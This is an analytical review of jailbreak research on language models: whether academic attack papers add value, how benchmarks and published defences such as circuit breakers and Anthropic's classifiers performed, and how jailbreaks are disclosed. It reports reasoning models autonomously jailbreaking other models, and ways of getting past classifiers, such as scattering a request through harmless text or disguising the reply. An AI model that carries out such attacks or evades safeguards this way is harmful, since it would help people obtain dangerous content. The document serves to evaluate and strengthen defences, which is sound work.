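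When a team does compare attacks on equal terms, a newer method may not do better than older ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compares four attacks with the same query budget. Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, is newer than PAIR and TAP. It did better than they did on some of the more robust models but worse overall. The paper attributes Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. A new method can therefore look like an advance because its inventors ran it with a stronger model.

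Rando's second comparison is with buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Rando argues that once researchers understood the technique, they did not write hundreds of papers with further examples. The influential work either found new ways to exploit overflows, such as redirecting a program to code already in memory, or developed defences, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

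This is a good argument against publishing every variation as research, but individual buffer overflows still matter to the people whose software contains them. Security researchers report those bugs to the software's makers and list them in public databases. Researchers could handle routine jailbreak findings the same way and reserve academic papers for findings that explain something new.

Rando also observes that researchers still evaluate robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors. He implies that people would have adopted the improvements if they had mattered. Habit may also explain this, since GCG has public code and years of earlier results to compare with. GCG is also a poor test for closed models, because its suffixes hardly worked on several of them. A defence tested only against a weak attack will look stronger than it is. If jailbreaks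 are evaluation tools, a much stronger attack is worth publishing even when it exploits nothing new.

### Rando's conditions and the replies

Rando thinks a jailbreak paper at a major conference should reveal a vulnerability in a model or defence whose makers claim it is robust. The requests it tests should also break the policy the model was trained to enforce. He would welcome work on the new threat models that come with new products, such as agents or multimodal models, but not another encoding, another fictional scenario, or a small change to a patched attack. Researchers already know patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

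Many-shot jailbreaking was worth a paper by these conditions, because it exploited the long inputs that developers had recently begun to allow. The condition about policy is harder to meet with closed models, because outsiders can read a company's usage policy but do not know exactly which requests the model was trained to refuse.

Rando records three replies to the essay. One is that researchers tend to overestimate the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees, and suggests that researchers discuss a project with outsiders before they start. Reviewers could apply some of his conditions fairly easily, for example by checking a new attack against Iyer and colleagues' catalogue of 507 types. But they have little influence over the total number of papers, since many appear online without peer review.

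Another reply is that incremental work draws people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees too, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. Some careers support the reply. Maksym Andriushchenko, for example, co-wrote the LAA attack and also worked on JailbreakBench and on Panfilov and colleagues' study, both of which help other researchers measure attacks. But we can't tell from a few successful careers how many people learned little from their first jailbreak paper. Students can also gain much of the same experience by rebuilding a published attack, without writing another paper.

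The last reply is that systems are becoming more robust. Rando agrees that they are in practice, but credits most of the improvement to the complicated closed systems around the models, and notes that people have broken every system in some way. Panfilov and colleagues' results for the models themselves are mixed. Three Llama 2 models and the smaller Llama 3 model resisted attacks much better than their general ability would predict, probably because of their safety training, but later Llama models lost that advantage. If systems keep improving, fewer attacks will work, and those that still do will be more informative.

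### Papers as monitoring

Robustness can fall as well as rise, so known attacks may be worth repeating on new models even when nobody expects to find a new weakness. Shen and colleagues did this on a small scale with JailbreakHub, their collection of 1,405 jailbreaks and software for testing them. They ran 55 prompts from the main families of jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 version | Questions alone | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
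|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model's willingness to answer the plain questions did not change, but by November, adding a jailbreak to a question made the model more likely to refuse it. In the same experiment, small changes to the wording of old prompts raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Repeating a fixed list would therefore have greatly overstated how much of the problem OpenAI had solved.

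Useful monitoring therefore needs new versions of the attacks, but not a new paper each time. Papers are a slow way to report on products that change every few months. Hagendorff and colleagues' August 2025 preprint tested nine models, and the journal version reported results for the same nine in February 2026. A standing test could cover each model at release, use the same requests and judge each time, and report even unremarkable results, such as failed attacks, which authors have less reason to write a paper about.

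Shen and colleagues proposed JailbreakHub as a tool for continuous risk assessment and planned to update it twice a year. Systems that automatically rebuild attacks from published papers could supply more attacks for it. Panfilov and colleagues add that developers should retest existing products whenever a much stronger open model appears, because attackers can use the new model to attack those products. Researchers would still need to write papers to introduce new attacks and explain unexpected results. The difficulty is probably getting someone to maintain such a test, since universities tend to reward new findings more than upkeep.

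A standing test also encourages people to treat a good result as proof of safety. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed cases from industry and the research literature and found no settled view of what red teaming means or what role it should play in regulation. They thought it could be valuable, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective without making anyone much safer. Their paper came out in January 2024, before most of today's jailbreak papers, but the warning still applies to monitoring. Testers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but their attacks may fail only because they tried the wrong thing.

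Microsoft's red team also acknowledges doubts about how well current practice works. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the purpose of red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems, which goes beyond benchmark tests of a model. By that standard, a paper that sends 50 fixed requests to an API is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming. A standing test built from such papers could track known weaknesses in a model, but people would still have to examine what an attacker could do with the product built around it.

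### Do academic attacks resemble real misuse?

JailbreakHub is the closest thing to a record of the attacks ordinary users tried in 2023. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from 14 sources and grouped those with similar text into 131 clusters (the paper's "communities"). About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones spread to seven sources and lasted 208 days.

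Some academic attacks closely resemble these prompts. PAIR and TAP use role play and persuasion, and Shen and colleagues point out that automated methods often start from user-written jailbreaks. GCG's meaningless suffixes have little in common with them. Users generally wanted something they could copy and paste. They seem to have wanted it mostly for the free version of ChatGPT, since about 90% of the jailbreaks on one website were meant for GPT-3.5 and fewer than 3% for GPT-4.

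JailbreakHub does not show what people did with the prompts. The team used GPT-4 to write the forbidden questions for its tests, so they are not evidence of what users asked. The collection ends in December 2023 and may miss the jailbreaks people most wanted to protect. In one Discord group, members asked each other not to share prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and that family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

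Records of actual conversations could fill some of these gaps. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets, two of them from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They compared about 104,000 of these on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a small language model. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Only 3 of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. The largest difference was in length, equivalent to one kind of conversation being longer than the other in about 60% of random pairs.

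Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and that academic research may be the only source of truly new and highly complex jailbreaks. If so, we can learn little about current misuse from many academic attacks, though we might learn what users could copy later.

The conclusion depends on an unusual definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's and the model's text both scored at least 0.5 on an automatic toxicity measure, whatever the user intended. This definition could include a user who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back, but miss one who politely obtains instructions for a crime. Shen and colleagues used a different toxicity tool with the same threshold and found that only 0.01% of the replies to the original "Do Anything Now" family were toxic, so Creo and colleagues'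 method would probably have missed almost all of that family's successes.

A better definition would be hard to apply to millions of conversations. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreaks in large datasets, lists multi-turn attacks and the unclear boundary between jailbreaks and normal conversations among the main obstacles. Public datasets also have a bias that no definition can remove, because someone planning a serious crime has good reason not to let strangers read their chats.

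If users' jailbreaks are simple, that may be because nothing more complicated was necessary. The best copied prompts worked almost every time on GPT-3.5 for much of 2023. Creo and colleagues found that the chatbots' replies became less toxic while users' behaviour stayed about the same. But this finding comes from one dataset, and most of the decline was a single drop in June 2023, which they attribute to an update of the models. It does not show what users would do if simple jailbreaks stopped working altogether.

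There is good evidence that some academic attacks resemble the jailbreaks people share, but very little evidence on whether they resemble the ones that cause harm. Panfilov and colleagues say that jailbroken models have so far caused limited real-world harm, if any, and justify their work mainly by the risks from more capable systems.

### When a model can run the attack

A hand-written jailbreak loses much of its value if a model can produce similar ones on demand. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, could do this. Each received general instructions and a harmful goal, then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further human help. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored every reply for harm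 from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meant for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The reported success rate was 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 harmful requests drew a top-scoring reply at least once. Each request had about 360 chances to do so, from ten turns with each of 36 combinations of attacker and target. Only 7.89% of replies earned the top score in cybercrime, the most successful category, and 2.31% in drugs, the least successful. The judges agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.516 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

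The results for individual targets are more useful than the headline result. At least one attacker got a top score from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests and from GPT-4o on 61%, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3%. When the team sent the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of them. Comparing the two favours the attackers, who had many more attempts, but repetition alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

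Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the attacker's reasoning ability was essential. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. But one of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, also did badly, often because it revealed its tactics to the target. Panfilov and colleagues had considerable success with non-reasoning models by giving them detailed, established attack methods to follow. Reasoning may make such methods unnecessary, but it doesn't guarantee a good attacker and isn't always required.

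The attacking models mostly used strategies from their instructions, such as flattery and claims of an educational purpose, so the study found no new vulnerability in Rando's sense. It did show that someone without much skill could carry out a long, persuasive attack, a contribution similar to PAIR's.

Panfilov and colleagues studied how an attack's success depends on the abilities of the attacking and target models. They removed the safeguards from 22 open models, used them as attackers, and tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target, over 150 of them with closed targets. For each pair they took the best result from up to four attacks, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with higher scores tended to be more successful as attackers and more resistant as targets.

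They describe the relationship with a curve. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score, $t$ the target's and $s$ the attack success rate, the capability gap $g$ and the typical success rate are given by

$$g = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73g - 0.79$$

Panfilov and colleagues use this to forecast what will happen to human red teamers, whom they treat as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The formula gives these success rates:

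| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 97% | 5% |

In the last two rows, two more points on an exam more than halve the predicted success rate, so the forecast is very sensitive near the top of the scale. The human score is also an assumption, because no people took part in the experiment. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one attack to the next, which their simulated attackers could not do. The curve is better evidence about attacks by models. A trend based on one family of open models matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI quite well, but the four unusually robust Llama models did not fit the general pattern.

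Specially trained attackers may not fit Panfilov and colleagues' framework either. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover newer work, describes models with only a billion weights that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger ones. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones.

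If the trend holds, better attacking models can make a product easier to attack even if no one has a new idea. When a paper runs a familiar method with this year's best model and reports a higher success rate, the increase may come only from the better model. To show that the method itself is better, researchers would have to run the old and new methods with the same attacking model.

Papers that present another hand-written role-play scenario are now the least worth writing, because a model can produce and test many such scenarios with little effort. Automated methods have been less successful at finding new kinds of attack. Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that people discovered and automated methods did not find on their own, including spreading a request over several turns and splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. These strategies also worked across many models.

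## Did the papers change how developers defend their models?

A jailbreak paper that adds little to the literature could still be valuable if it led a developer to fix something. The best evidence would be a developer's own statement that a specific paper prompted a specific fix. Using a university's attack or benchmark to test models is weaker evidence, because the developer may not change the product in response to the results. A defence paper that cites university attacks as the reason for its work is weaker evidence still, because every defence paper has to give some reason. If models become harder to break after the papers appear, something else may have caused it.

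University researchers have clearly influenced how developers test their models. There is much less evidence that their work changed the defences, and the largest improvements came in an area developers had their own reasons to protect.

### Fixes that developers credit to outsiders

Developers rarely credit a university jailbreak paper publicly with a specific fix, partly because they often patch models without announcing it. The JailbreakBench team, for example, could only guess that OpenAI had patched its models against the GCG suffixes in the team's archive.

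Changes to an interface are easier to see, but their causes are just as hard to establish. GPT-6 Astra no longer provides the token probabilities that Andriushchenko and his co-authors used in their 2024 attack. But OpenAI withholds them whenever a model's reasoning is on, so the restriction may be unrelated to jailbreaks.

The clearer examples involve government testers. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its work with developers in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). His team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its safeguard classifiers. Davies says that in both cases the testers found attacks, reported them and helped fix them. This is the testers' account, but in its papers on the classifiers, Anthropic also thanks the institute for red teaming them.

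### Academic tests inside the companies

OpenAI has used StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues designed to catch empty jailbreaks, in several of its system cards. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes four jailbreak tests. One used jailbreaks found in real ChatGPT conversations, another applied publicly known jailbreaks to the company's own test questions, a third used jailbreaks from human red teamers, and the fourth was StrongREJECT. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* list only the last two.

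OpenAI also adopted a metric from the StrongREJECT paper, goodness@0.1, which measures how safe a model remains against the 10% of attacks that work best on each request. This is stricter than an average over all attacks, which can be high because the model resists the weak ones. StrongREJECT uses attacks from the literature, so OpenAI was testing its products against published jailbreak methods.

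It is harder to tell whether the results changed anything. OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini did about as well as o1 on the jailbreak tests, which suggests that the company used the tests partly to check that new models had not become worse. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* describes GPT-5's StrongREJECT results as comparable to those of o3 and GPT-4o. Several groups still reported jailbreaking GPT-5 after its release.

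Companies' own tests can also stop being useful. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer revealed small changes in safety. OpenAI created a harder set and planned to stop publishing the old one. A university benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can become outdated in the same way, but the researchers who built it may have moved on to other work by then.

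*HarmBench* (2024), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at several universities, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and elsewhere, reached developers less directly. It was a response to attack papers whose results could not be compared. The team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models under the same rules. They also proposed a defence that runs an attack during safety training and teaches the model to refuse the prompts the attack finds. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this pairing of attacks and defences as one of the benchmark's main strengths.

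Anthropic later drew on attack techniques from HarmBench and StrongREJECT to test its safeguard classifiers. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used HarmBench in a joint study of jailbreak defences. Neither use shows that a developer put Mazeika and colleagues' own training method into a product.

### Circuit breakers and the trouble with published defences

Some researchers who had published attacks later designed defences. Three people who had introduced GCG, along with Andriushchenko, were among the ten who wrote *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their method, circuit breaking, changes a model's internal representations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) so that the model cannot continue a harmful answer coherently even after starting one. It does not teach the model to refuse particular prompts.

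The training uses harmful examples $x_s$ and harmless examples $x_r$. If $h$ is the original model's representation and $h'$ is the representation in the model being trained, training reduces

$$L = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h(x_s), h'(x_s))\big) + c_r \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term therefore pushes the model away from its old way of processing harmful text. The second term keeps its processing of harmless text the same, so that it remains useful. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ set how much each term counts. In the team's tests, circuit breaking cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B.

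A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the protected models. The attack altered the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words, so it needed access to the weights. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over directly to ordinary jailbreaks, but argued that the original paper had overestimated its defence.

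Attacks written in words have since beaten circuit breakers too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested. They blame how researchers evaluate defences. Researchers usually try a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. A defence can pass both tests because its designers trained it on similar attacks.

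An academic defence paper is weak evidence of protection unless someone who knows how the defence works has seriously tried to break it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defence by hand and release it in a form others can easily attack. They also checked their own successful attacks by hand, because attacks can fool automatic judges as well as defences. A defence that survives these tests may still fail against a better attack later. Nasr and colleagues still see some practical value in filters, which can stop unsophisticated attackers.

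The circuit-breakers paper suggested using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations, to detect harmful output and stop it. Anthropic's latest classifiers contain a probe of this kind. But the Anthropic team traces the idea to several earlier papers, the oldest from 2016, so the circuit-breakers paper was at most one of several influences.

### How Anthropic's classifiers work

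The best-documented defence of a commercial model is the set of safeguard classifiers that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful requests in a subject area. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so one answer would not be enough. In a simplified calculation with ten independent steps, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step would get all ten about 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$).

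The team started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals but block advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests covering these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team expanded this data by translating it, rewording it and combining it with known jailbreaks. It also asked a model to invent new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. If a new threat appears, the team can change the rules and generate new training data instead of collecting examples by hand.

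Two classifiers were trained on this data. The input classifier checks the user's message. The output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the reply. The user can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for the whole reply to be checked.

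Anthropic offered 405 people payment to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on this, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. One initially seemed to, but only because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

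Many of the better attacks exploited the grading system. Some participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that earned points by including a lot of information. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chat service, so its strong result did not show that a usable product could be as secure. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests of chemical-weapons requests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But people had not attacked that version directly, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it resists adaptive attacks.

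Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. Safety training only reduced the success rate from 16% to 14%, but adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.

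### What Anthropic took from universities

Sharma and colleagues cite university work at several points. They explain that developers commonly train models to refuse prompts that red teamers have found, but that these models remain vulnerable to attacks including GCG and many-shot jailbreaking. The team's own experiments also showed that training against one kind of attack did not reliably protect a model against others. Together, these limitations led the team to try classifiers.

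The team also cites a 2024 paper by Taeyoun Kim and two co-authors, who argued that checking a model's output, as part of Anthropic's design does, would stop many current jailbreaks. To build its automated tests, the team used a method from h4rm3l, a benchmark by Moussa Doumbouya and colleagues that combines simple techniques into more complicated attacks. The techniques came from published papers, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and from Anthropic's own red teaming.

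This is good evidence that university research shaped the tests and some evidence that it shaped the design. But many-shot jailbreaking came from Anthropic, and the paper's two examples of universal jailbreaks came from ChatGPT users ("Do Anything Now") and a hobbyist known as Pliny ("God-Mode"). Sharma and colleagues do cite a study of "Do Anything Now" by Shen and colleagues.

### Later versions of the classifiers

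Further testing broke the first design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that arose because each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its reply so that the output classifier could not understand it without seeing the request.

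These attacks also made the model's answers worse. On a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues connected this drop to findings by Souly and colleagues and by Nikolić and colleagues. Cunningham's team did not treat the lost accuracy as protection, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find another that did less damage.

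Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This worked better but cost more, so the team then added a cheaper first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, a probe performs the first check. It costs almost nothing because it uses numbers that the main model has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

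$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
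|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about 29 times less compute than the first design, which is an impressive reduction. The paper's headline figure of 40-fold compares it with the more compute-intensive exchange classifier instead. The paper also compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published a year earlier, but the team's newer version of the first design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

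The evidence for greater security is weaker because so few attacks succeeded. If the final version had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming the discoveries were independent. The questions and payments also changed between some tests.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme had also failed to find one for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools, so the final version might also fail against different testers.

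### How hard are the models to break now?

Outside Anthropic, the most cited evidence of progress is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one, and more than seven hours on the other. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

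The two times measure slightly different things. For the first system, the experts used an already public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it, whereas they had to invent an attack for the second. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the change a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That figure compares two systems in one heavily defended subject, although the wording makes it sound like a general trend.

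AISI's experts work with the developers whose safeguards they test, and they expect a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. They measure whether a model complies, not whether a novice could use the answer. Davies says that on one model his team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request, and that recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours.

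The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress to companies' investment in safeguards, including better safety training, Anthropic's classifiers and faster repair of newly found jailbreaks. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This suggests that greater capability alone would not have made models robust, but it does not show where the companies got their ideas for safeguards.

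A newer comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), names the four models it covers. The team tested them in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. They assembled 67 attack techniques, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The team called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

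| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-chosen | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates are for random search. On Grok 4.5, about one random combination in 16 was universal, so an attacker would not have to pay for many attempts. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the team found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could measure. Even so, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, warns that the estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are not market prices.

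The two strongest models may still be easy to break in other ways. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, which do not change in response to the model's answers, and Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of test inadequate. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, and finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to 3 in every 1,000 being universal. FAR.AI has also red-teamed versions of the classifiers made by Anthropic, one of the developers it ranked.

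The results for the weaker models are more conclusive, because the attacks succeeded. Timm and colleagues argue that the developers of these models could have stopped the attacks with defences that their competitors had already described publicly. Grok's developer does seem to have improved its defences in biology, where the experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The newer model was no better in the other four areas.

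The gap between companies weakens the case that the papers made models safer. All four developers could read the same papers, but two of them still sold models that simple combinations of known techniques could break. Published attacks may have helped companies that wanted strong safeguards, but they did not lead every company to build them.

Some specialists have nevertheless become more optimistic. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, told The Cognitive Revolution in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that he had worked on attacks and defences for a decade and until recently had doubted that developers could build effective safeguards against people trying to cause as much harm as possible.

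### Would developers have done this anyway?

Developers would have known that their models' refusals were easy to bypass even without the academic papers. Anthropic and DeepMind were red teaming language models before the wave of academic papers, and ChatGPT's users were sharing their own jailbreaks. Three of the four jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran on o1 did not depend on a university benchmark, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested the model before its release.

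Developers also had reasons other than the papers for choosing which subjects to defend. The best-documented progress is in biological misuse. Anthropic built its classifiers to meet commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks from more capable models. Jailbreak papers test requests of every kind, from insults to phishing emails, so if they had driven the improvements, one might expect models to have become more robust across that range. Milder requests did not get similar protection, even though papers about them kept appearing.

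The papers probably influenced developers' methods more than their priorities. Companies could have built a benchmark like StrongREJECT themselves but had less reason to publish one that competitors could also use. FAR.AI noted in its announcement that developers usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with the previous one. Shared tests let outsiders compare companies, and most of the widely used ones came at least partly from universities.

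Without GCG, developers might also have taken longer to learn that a meaningless string found on an open model could work on a closed one, and that hiding a model's weights therefore did not protect it from such attacks. Ordinary users were unlikely to discover this, and a company that discovered it internally could have kept the result to itself.

The contributions of universities and companies are hard to separate because the same people often work in both. University researchers took part in Anthropic's red-teaming programme. Carlini, who co-wrote the GCG paper, now works at Anthropic, and Sharma and colleagues thank Javier Rando, among others, for advice. Developers may have learned as much from talking to academics or hiring them as from reading their papers.

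Even if the academic contribution was large, most of it could have come from a few papers. Developers' documents repeatedly cite the same ones, including GCG, StrongREJECT and HarmBench. Lesser-known papers may still matter in ways that citations do not show. Timm and colleagues collected techniques from published papers, code repositories and online communities, and usually adapted them because developers quickly block famous prompts. Anthropic's team also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaks to generate more for training. An obscure paper could easily have supplied one of those descriptions, but outsiders may be unable to check because Anthropic keeps some details of its system secret for security reasons.

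## How do findings reach developers, and what does publication risk?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can tell the developer, publish it, or do both. The settled practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that no similar process works for jailbreaks. Many developers have no official way to report one. Those that do usually make researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with no end date, and they grade reports by rules that outsiders cannot read.

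Both authors know the process firsthand. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Because FAR.AI might gain work from the essay's proposals, the essay's claims are worth checking against the companies' own pages, which support most of them.

### Where a report can go

If a university team finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons, it can apply to join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000, added GPT-5.6 and began taking applications on a rolling basis. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty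 Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its safeguard classifiers. Participants get free access to the system they attack and can submit a report at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two, and in biology both companies now seem to have them.

The gap is also wider than the essay suggests. The essay describes the two programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. A team with a jailbreak for chemical weapons might not qualify for either.

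OpenAI also runs a public Safety Bug Bounty, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI rules out jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information, but it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix.

Anthropic's main bug bounty policy, dated May 2026, also excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives another address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to disclose a dangerous jailbreak safely. However, Anthropic does not say what happens to a jailbreak report after it arrives.

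Reports sent to a developer's safety address may get little response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

Google and Meta also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers people to use the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them explain how the jailbreak worked or guaranteed a response.

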